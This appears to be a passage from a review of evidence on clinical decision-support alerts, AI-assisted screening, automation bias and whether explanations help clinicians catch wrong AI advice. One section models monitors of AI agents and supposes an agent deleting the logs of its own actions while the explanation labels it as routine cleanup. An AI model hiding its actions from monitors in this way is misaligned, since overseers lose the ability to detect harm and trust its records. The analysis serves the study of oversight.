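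At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without them (8.6%), a relative risk of 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72). This difference is worrying, and the overall result does not show it.

This result is worth taking seriously for three reasons. The researchers added a test for differences among hospitals to their plan before alerts began at either of these two. The death rate there had also been 8.6% two years before the trial, which suggests that the comparison group's rate was not unusually low. Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start reduced the relative risk to 1.58, but the interval (1.08 to 2.31) still excluded 1.

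However, the researchers divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. There are 31 ways to divide six hospitals into two groups, and some others, such as urban and suburban, would have seemed just as natural. The planned test for any difference among the six gave a borderline P value of 0.05, meaning that differences at least this large would occur about 5% of the time if the alert had the same effect everywhere. The researchers also examined possible explanations for the deaths, including extra fluids, drugs and the number of other alerts, but none accounted for them.

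The results from the four teaching hospitals are another reason for caution. In those hospitals, 7.9% of patients with alerts died, compared with 9.0% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Across all six hospitals, the death rate was 8.9% in both groups. If the alerts caused deaths at the other two hospitals, then either they prevented some at the teaching hospitals or chance affected at least one of the results.

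Later evidence makes it unlikely that the alerts harm patients in general. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 12 studies that reported deaths and found a relative risk of death of 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03) with alerts. They did not analyze non-teaching hospitals separately, so their result does not rule out harm there.

The apparent rise in deaths is probably exaggerated and may be entirely due to chance. The evidence justifies monitoring deaths at smaller hospitals that use these alerts, but it does not show that the alerts are dangerous there. Wilson and colleagues similarly describe the finding as "hypothesis generating". They ran the trial without asking patients for consent because they assumed that an informational alert posed minimal risk, but later concluded that this assumption was wrong.

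Study design also seems to have affected what researchers believed about these alerts. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten earlier non-randomized studies had reported better outcomes for patients, while the randomized trials were less favourable. Hospitals that introduce an alert often change other things at the same time, so comparing patients before and after can make the alert appear responsible for the effects of those other changes.

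### Breast screening in Sweden

The results for breast screening are more encouraging. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, an AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

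Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the increase was not due to radiologists becoming more suspicious overall.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. These cancers are often aggressive, so their rate reflects what matters to patients more closely than the detection rate does. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% reduction that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ranged from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

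The researchers designed the trial to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than the old one. The upper limit of 18% falls just inside that margin. This result is valuable even if interval cancers did not fall, because an earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%.

The counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) show why the increase in detection may overstate the benefit to patients. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. Over the following two years, another 82 cancers appeared in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. Women were randomly assigned, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Yet AI-supported screening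 found 76 more, and only 11 fewer appeared later.

Unless the gap is due to chance, most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been detected within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. We can't use the detection rate to separate the harmful cancers from the harmless ones, because both raise it. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), which is a hopeful sign, but the numbers are small and the researchers report the difference only descriptively.

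Screening has two advantages over the kidney alert. The AI system changed the number of radiologists who read each image, so its effect did not depend entirely on a clinician responding to a message. A confirmed cancer also leads to established treatment, whereas doctors who learned of a kidney injury had no proven remedy to offer.

### How far oversight measures are from harm

A trial of the code-review panel would also have to choose what to count. Harm prevented is the outcome that matters, but serious failures may be too rare for a trial of reasonable size to detect. The number of flaws caught is usually the best substitute, if researchers also record how serious each flaw is and how many sound changes reviewers block. Ratings of trust are much easier to collect, but the Nigerian health workers approved of the feedback in 95% of visits even though on-site physicians saw almost no improvement.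 Tests of whether people can predict a model's output, which are common in laboratory studies of explanations, rank between flaws caught and trust ratings as a substitute.

The table orders these measures by a judgment of how many further steps must go right before a better score leads to less harm, from most steps to fewest.

| Measure | What improves in the code-review case | Why harm might not fall |
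|---|---|---|
| Trust | Reviewers say they have confidence in the panel | They may have just as much confidence in a panel that misleads them |
| Understanding | Reviewers can explain what the agent did | They may understand a change correctly and still fail to see that it is dangerous |
| Prediction of the model | Reviewers can forecast what the agent will do on a new task | They may forecast routine behaviour well and miss the rare failure |
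| Flaws caught | Reviewers block more faulty changes | The extra flaws may be trivial, or reviewers may miss more of the serious ones |
| Harm prevented | Users suffer fewer outages and security breaches | This is the outcome itself, though a small or short trial may see too few events to measure it |

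## Ignored alerts and long-term effects in hospital records

The decision-support studies that Kouri and colleagues reviewed lasted ten months on average. In ordinary practice, clinicians get alerts from several systems at once for years, and hospital software logs their responses. Researchers can use these logs to study how clinicians handle alerts under a real workload, which trial reports seldom describe.

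*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of records for 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Each year, a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and clinicians as a group accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

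### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

A clinician overrides a drug alert by going ahead with the prescription that triggered it. The newest pooled override rates are for alerts warning that two drugs may interact. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and found a pooled rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) found a rate of 90% across 16 studies. Rates in single studies ranged from 55% to 96% in the newer review, so neither average is a good guide to the rate at a particular hospital.

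Prescribers often override even the most serious alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts between 2019 and 2021. Most of these overrides were probably sound, since the hospital's pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Half of all the alerts concerned a single pair of blood thinners, and the software did not use patient details such as ECG results.

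Ignored alerts are a greater concern at other hospitals. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and clinicians accepted 40% of the rest. Reviewers examined 496 overrides and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The overrides came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so their colleagues may have done better.

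Across the studies in O'Sullivan's review, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The type of alert explains some of this variation. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reviewers judged at least 63% of allergy overrides appropriate in every study, but the share for drug interaction overrides ranged from 0% to 95%.

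An override rate is therefore a poor measure of safety unless someone has checked whether the overrides were appropriate, and few researchers report such checks. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Only one gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from a baseline, after allowing for other causes. By this definition, clinicians who have always correctly overridden 90% of alerts do not have alert fatigue.

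The logs also omit much of what happens after an alert. A doctor who overrides a warning may watch the patient more closely, and one who cancels an order may enter it again five minutes later. Harm is even harder to find, and only five of O'Sullivan's 44 studies measured clinical outcomes. For *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues had pharmacists read more than 2,000 patient charts at five Australian hospitals, before and after the hospitals adopted electronic records. Only two of the hospitals turned on interaction alerts.

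The pharmacists found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 (0.5%) had harmed a patient. The alerts did not significantly change harm or the number of clinically relevant interactions. This result covers only one kind of alert, and *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a broader evidence review, found that computerized prescribing with decision support was associated with fewer medication errors overall, though the evidence that it prevented injuries was weaker.

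### Too many alerts, or too few worth reading

There are two common explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, where clinicians get more alerts than they have time or attention to process, so they miss good ones along with bad ones. The other is learned distrust, where clinicians find that most alerts are irrelevant and stop taking them seriously, even when they have time to read them. Removing almost any alert should help if overload is the main problem, but if distrust is, a larger share of the alerts has to be worth reading.

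Ancker and colleagues' records offer some support for both explanations. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder, so a 20% acceptance rate would fall to 14%. The number of patients they saw made no difference, so general busyness does not seem to be the cause. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Repeats seldom contain anything new, so this result fits learned distrust.

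The researchers also tested whether clinicians respond less to an alert as they get used to it. They followed six new reminders for at least six months each, and only one, for flu vaccines, showed an early peak followed by a decline. Patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, which could explain the decline. Six reminders are too few to settle the question, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

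Their evidence for overload is also limited because it compares different clinicians. Those who get more reminders per visit tend to have sicker patients, and may have better reasons to postpone a routine test. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept reminders, whereas simple overload would make them less likely to.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes a warning for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Clinicians accepted the warning 60% to 66% of the time in every year from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of a steady decline. They accepted it in 40% of cases where the patient had taken such a drug before and, judging from the study's counts, in about 96% of other cases. Differences between departments may explain some of this gap, but it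 suggests that clinicians were responding to whether the warning was useful for the particular patient.

Interviews also suggest that the relevance of alerts matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said staff felt no fatigue from their system's alerts because the alerts were so ineffective that nobody relied on them. A clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* was willing to tolerate false alarms about serious dangers. Overall, the evidence that relevance matters is somewhat stronger than the evidence that the number of alerts alone does.

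### Removing, ranking and enforcing alerts

If staff ignore alerts because too many are irrelevant, removing the least useful ones should improve responses. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore that kept only its "severe" interaction alerts. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of flagged orders that staff cancelled rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

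That is a relative increase of about 40%, but staff may not have changed their behaviour. Among orders with a single alert, acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. If staff had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced the same rise. The hospital could not check this because its earlier records did not separate the two levels. It had also hoped that staff would pay more attention to other kinds of alert, but acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7% and that of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

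The acceptance rate also does not reflect a fall in the number of cancelled orders, from about 3,300 in the five months before the change to about 2,900 in the five months after. Whether this made patients less safe depends on how many of the missing cancellations would have been worthwhile, which cannot be determined from the records.

A randomized trial in nine intensive care units provides better evidence for ranking alerts. *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a summary from the nurse leaders' organization AONL, reports that when the software warned only about drug combinations that were high-risk in intensive care, patients received 12% fewer of them. The trial counted the drugs that patients received, so a change in the mix of alerts alone could not have produced the result.

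Hospitals can also replace pop-ups with notices that clinicians can read when they choose. This interrupts them less but makes the advice easier to miss, and advice that appears automatically did better in the head-to-head trials in Van de Velde's review. A sensible compromise is to reserve pop-ups for the most dangerous cases. The Baltimore study cites several others in which clinicians accepted more of the critical alerts when these were more intrusive than the rest.

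A hard stop goes further and prevents the clinician from continuing until they meet some condition. The warfarin alert described earlier worked roughly this way, and it delayed treatment that four patients needed. The risk is general. In the primary care data, reviewers approved of 338 overrides and disapproved of 158, so a rule that blocked them all would have reversed about two good decisions for every bad one.

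### A thousand false alarms for nine real ones

Monitors for AI agents face the same problem in a more extreme form, because serious misbehaviour may be very rare. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions, of which 10 are harmful. An automated monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The share of alarms that are real is

(10 × 0.90) / (10 × 0.90 + 99,990 × 0.01) ≈ 9 / 1,009,

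or about 0.9%. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time and would miss every harmful session.

Catching more harmful sessions would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, because a monitor that caught all 10 would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. If the monitor still caught 9 of the 10, cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 109 alarms, of which 9 (8%) would be real. Reviewers would then have much more reason to take each alarm seriously.

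Now suppose the company adds an explanation to each alarm, showing which of the agent's internal features triggered the monitor. If each explanation takes one minute to read, all 1,009 take about 17 hours, or nearly two hours for each real alarm. That may be a reasonable use of time if a harmful session means a security breach, but only if the explanations improve decisions or save time elsewhere.

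Suppose a full investigation takes ten minutes and always gives the right answer. Investigating every alarm would then take 168 hours. An explanation could save much of that time by letting reviewers dismiss obvious false alarms at a glance. The table compares two explanations that each lead reviewers to dismiss about 80% of alarms this way.

| Approach | Hours of work | Harmful sessions found, of the 9 flagged |
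|---|---|---|
| Investigate every alarm, with no explanations | 168 | 9 |
| Investigate 309 alarms chosen at random, with no explanations | 52 | 2.8 on average |
| Useful explanation: reviewers dismiss 800 false alarms and 1 real one | 52 | 8 |
| Merely reassuring explanation: reviewers dismiss 80% of false alarms and 80% of real ones | 50 | 1.8 on average |

With the useful explanation, a company saves 116 hours but misses one harmful session. A company with time to investigate everything might refuse that trade, but one with only 52 hours would find nearly three times as many harmful sessions by using the explanation.

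The reassuring explanation is worse than choosing alarms at random, because reviewers spend 17 hours reading text that does not help them tell real alarms from false ones. This could happen if every flagged session had the same label, such as "routine file cleanup", whether the agent was deleting temporary files or the logs of its own actions. Faster dismissal helps only if reviewers dismiss a much larger share of the false alarms than of the real ones.

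The company's records would look almost identical in the two cases. In both, reviewers would dismiss about 800 alarms at a glance and finish in about 50 hours. To tell the explanations apart, the company would need to know which sessions were harmful. The alarm log would also omit the tenth harmful session, because the monitor never flagged it.

### Whether people lose skill when they rely on a tool

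A tool that helps people with a task could also make them worse at it when the tool is absent or wrong. Colonoscopy is a good setting in which to look for this effect because doctors record how often they find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors still did some examinations unaided. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In about three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations, a fall of 6.0 points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

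The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the number of examinations had also risen from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients could have lowered the detection rate. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency for more ordinary results to follow unusually high ones. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

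In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, questioned whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors may have changed their habits instead. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of their job when a tool reliably handles one. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails, for example by scheduling practice with the AI off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had set out to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

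A prospective study has since found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal.

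This does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last period with the first was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that interval would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the study, which could have masked some loss of skill.

The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may fade once the AI is gone. Doctors who are used to on-screen markers may search less actively on days without them, then return to their old habits after they stop using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A temporary drop in vigilance is more likely to explain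 that result than a lasting loss of ability.

Even a temporary drop in unaided performance could distort trials. After doctors in Poland began using the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it, so the AI appeared to raise detection by about three percentage points. Both figures were below the 28.4% they had achieved before the AI was introduced. If reviewers in a trial of the code-review panel alternated between working with and without it, the panel could look useful partly because it had made their unaided work worse. Researchers could detect this by measuring the reviewers' performance before they first saw the panel.

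## Experiments that give clinicians wrong AI advice

Hospital logs record whether a clinician followed a piece of advice, but seldom whether the advice was right. In a planted-error experiment, researchers avoid this problem by choosing cases with known answers. They attach wrong advice to some of the cases and count how often clinicians follow it.

Automation bias takes two forms in these experiments: following wrong advice (an error of commission) and missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission).

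*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors reading breast images, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion instead of the correct answer. This can overstate the AI's influence, because some doctors would have given the same wrong answer without it. Suppose 40 of 100 doctors agree with an AI's wrong diagnosis, and 25 of 100 similar doctors reach the same diagnosis without advice. The AI then misled only about 15 of those 40. To estimate this effect, researchers need unaided answers to the same cases or to very similar ones.

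These experiments also need cases with correct advice, because if all the advice were wrong, participants who distrusted everything would score well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but the model scored 92% on its own. The physicians who had GPT-4 apparently made little use of advice that was better than their own judgment.

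### Following a wrong suggestion and missing an unflagged cancer

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) is the best-known experiment that planted errors in AI advice. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust in the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

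| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Both columns describe radiologists who saw suggestions, so the drop in accuracy between them combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. It does not show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI's error rate was also far higher than in systems used in clinics, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

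In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, with and without AI marks. Some of the marks pointed to harmless features of the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the marks and 23.3% with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%.

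Each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings, so the very experienced readers may be more susceptible to wrong AI advice than they appear. But experts could plausibly find it easier to reject a wrong mark on a blood vessel than a wrong BI-RADS rating, because they can look at the marked spot and see whether it is an aneurysm, whereas a rating gives them nothing specific to check.

Errors of omission have received less study. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The experiment was small and included unusually many AI errors, but a drop of that size is worrying. An explanation attached to each prompt could not have prevented it, because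 the missed cancers had no prompt. Explanations attached to a monitor's alarms have the same limitation when the monitor does not flag an AI agent's harmful action.

### A heatmap that pointed to the wrong part of the X-ray

In a trial published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps clinicians notice when an AI's advice is wrong. The question mattered in practice because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration had called on developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians could review it.

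The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, tested online between April 2022 and January 2023. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. Accuracy was the share of these judgments that were correct.

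According to The Hospitalist, the first two of the nine cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' baseline accuracy. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation alongside the model's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone (the AI-only arm).

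One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Another always predicted a high likelihood of heart failure for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, according to the trial registration reproduced by Syfrah. This second model was biased only for heart failure and gave standard predictions for the other two diseases.

The explanation was a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. For the model biased by age, it highlighted signs of low bone density instead of the lungs. For the model biased by weight, it highlighted body fat, one of the researchers told Axios (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). The researchers meant these explanations to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice the problem and stop relying on the model.

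| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | |
| Standard model | 76% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 62% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 64% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The harm from the biased model was about four times as large as the benefit from the standard model. We can isolate the heatmap's effect by comparing clinicians who saw the same kind of model with and without it. The heatmap was associated with a gain of 1.5 points for the standard model and 2.3 points for the biased one. The 2.3-point gain is a null result because its confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2, includes zero.

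Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the explanations had "seemingly no effect" on overreliance, but the confidence interval includes gains large enough to be useful, such as five points. The trial is still strong evidence that a heatmap would not cancel the harm, since even a gain of 7.2 points, the top of the interval, would recover less than two thirds of the estimated loss.

Most of the lost accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. In a case shown by the University of Michigan, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the heatmap clearly highlighted features outside the lungs.

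### Why the heatmap did not expose the bias

The heatmap in that case showed only a location, so clinicians had to do the rest of the reasoning to benefit from it. They had to notice that the coloured areas were on bone, realize that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, conclude that the model was probably using it as a clue to the patient's age, and disregard the model's prediction. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

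Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. A clinician who didn't know this might dismiss a bright patch on a rib as a flaw in the heatmap rather than recognize it as a sign of bias.

The bias would also have been hard to recognize because each clinician saw only three biased cases. An 80-year-old who is struggling to breathe may well have pneumonia, so a high prediction looks reasonable. The problem becomes clear when the model gives a high prediction to one old patient after another, whatever their lungs look like. Someone auditing the model across hundreds of patients could find such a bias much more easily than a doctor treating one of them.

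The accuracy figures do not show whether clinicians misunderstood the heatmaps or understood them and followed the predictions anyway. If they misunderstood, training or a clearer explanation might help, and the researchers suggest trying text instead of images. If they understood the heatmaps but still followed the predictions, a clearer explanation probably wouldn't help much.

The trial used an online survey to test the heatmaps of its time on clinicians with a median age of 34 who did not specialise in reading X-rays. A radiologist might have found the same heatmaps more useful. The code-review panel also has an advantage over heatmaps, because a label such as "skipping a check" describes the problem in words. The reviewer would not have to interpret a coloured patch, but would have to judge whether the label was right.

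### Written explanations and wrong explanations

Written explanations can be persuasive even when the AI is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared them with heatmaps in a study of 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

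Three radiologists had rated how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct. Clinical correctness is separate from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning. For example, a heatmap that highlights bone may be faithful to a biased model, even though bone is the wrong place to look for pneumonia. The researchers split the explanations into a more correct half and a less correct half, and expected the explanations' effect to depend on whether the AI was right.

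| | More correct explanation | Less correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Supports the right answer | Casts doubt on the right answer |
| AI is wrong | Makes the wrong answer convincing | Helps to reveal the error |

Average accuracy across all cases did not differ significantly among the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with only a written explanation than with only a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. When the written explanation was one of the more correct ones, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI's error than when they saw no explanation.

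When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with written explanations than with heatmaps. Text seems to have made them more likely to agree with the AI in general, which lowers accuracy when the AI is wrong.

The combination of text and heatmap did best when the explanation matched the AI's performance, being more correct for right answers and less correct for wrong ones. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. With mismatched explanations, people would have been better off seeing none. An overseer cannot know in advance which kind they have, so an explanation tool is useful only if its explanations tend to look worse when the model is wrong. Developers can check this before recruiting users. For the code-review panel, they could compare the labels on changes known to be faulty with those on changes known to be sound.

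Participants ranked the AI with written explanations highest on average. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the researchers had made all the AIs equally accurate. A hospital that chose a tool by surveying its doctors might well pick the one that misled them most.

Heatmaps look more useful in Kayser and colleagues' experiment than in Jabbour's trial, perhaps because the experiment encouraged participants to pay attention to them. Kayser and colleagues asked participants after each case how useful the explanation had been and doubled the pay of the top 20%. Participants also had time to read. They took 36.0 seconds per X-ray with no explanation and 43.1 seconds with both kinds of explanation, an increase of about 20% that might be impractical in a busy clinic.

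### Whether doctors look at explanations and act on them

If explanations help doctors catch bad advice, doctors should look at them more when the advice seems wrong. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested this with 19 intensive-care doctors in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while they treated a mannequin in a simulated ward and chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation on a screen, with four kinds of explanation, and could change their doses.

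The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75. The researchers conclude that the recommendation attracted almost all of the extra attention, but acknowledge that the study was too small to detect a modest increase in attention to the explanations. At most, the study suggests that doctors noticed when something was wrong without relying heavily on the explanations to find out what.

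The clinicians did not accept all the unsafe advice as given. For the blood-pressure drug, their final doses were much further from the AI's recommendation in unsafe scenarios than in safe ones (0.30 against 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute), though some of that difference may be due only to the unsafe recommendations being extreme. For fluid, the distance was about the same in both.

In an earlier study by the same team, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed doses of fluid and one drug for 16 patients described on a computer. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses that other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the patient details that had influenced it most. The AI's advice alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of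 90 millilitres an hour, compared with 85 when it came with the explanation. The drug dose shifted by the same amount with or without the explanation.

The explanation therefore did not increase adherence, but adherence is an imperfect measure of its value. These patients had no agreed correct dose, so the study could not show whether following the AI was a good decision. If an explanation led doctors to follow 10 more good recommendations and reject 10 more bad ones, it would improve 20 decisions without changing average adherence.

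The explanation may also have been too weak to affect anyone. Several doctors said the details it listed did not seem medically plausible. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not predict how much they looked at the explanations in the simulated ward, or how closely they followed the explained advice in the computer study.

### The wider record in medical imaging

These experiments are unusual in testing explanations on wrong advice. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI that analyzes medical images. The table shows how many of these studies explicitly measured each effect.

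| Effect on clinicians | Studies that measured it | Studies that found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Resistance to wrong AI advice | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Of the other four studies in the last row, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases it was set up to misclassify. In the study with mixed results, explanations increased clinicians' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions.

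The 68% for diagnostic decisions is probably too favourable. One of the studies behind it tested 35 neurosurgeons on 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The review counts this as a benefit, but the prediction accounts for 5.2 of the 6 points gained, and the 0.8 points added by the heatmap were not statistically significant. Many of the studies were also small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

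Other studies in that stronger group also give little support to heatmaps and more detailed explanations. When researchers gave 45 emergency physicians AI predictions with heatmaps during real shifts, the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations reduced understanding and accuracy.

Most of the studies tested heatmaps and other feature attributions, which usually improved clinicians' opinions of the AI but had a less clear effect on their decisions. Example-based explanations and concept-based ones, which use ideas clinicians already work with, more often improved both. In one study, example-based explanations raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. The panel of labeled features is closest to a concept-based explanation, but only six of the 51 studies tested that kind.

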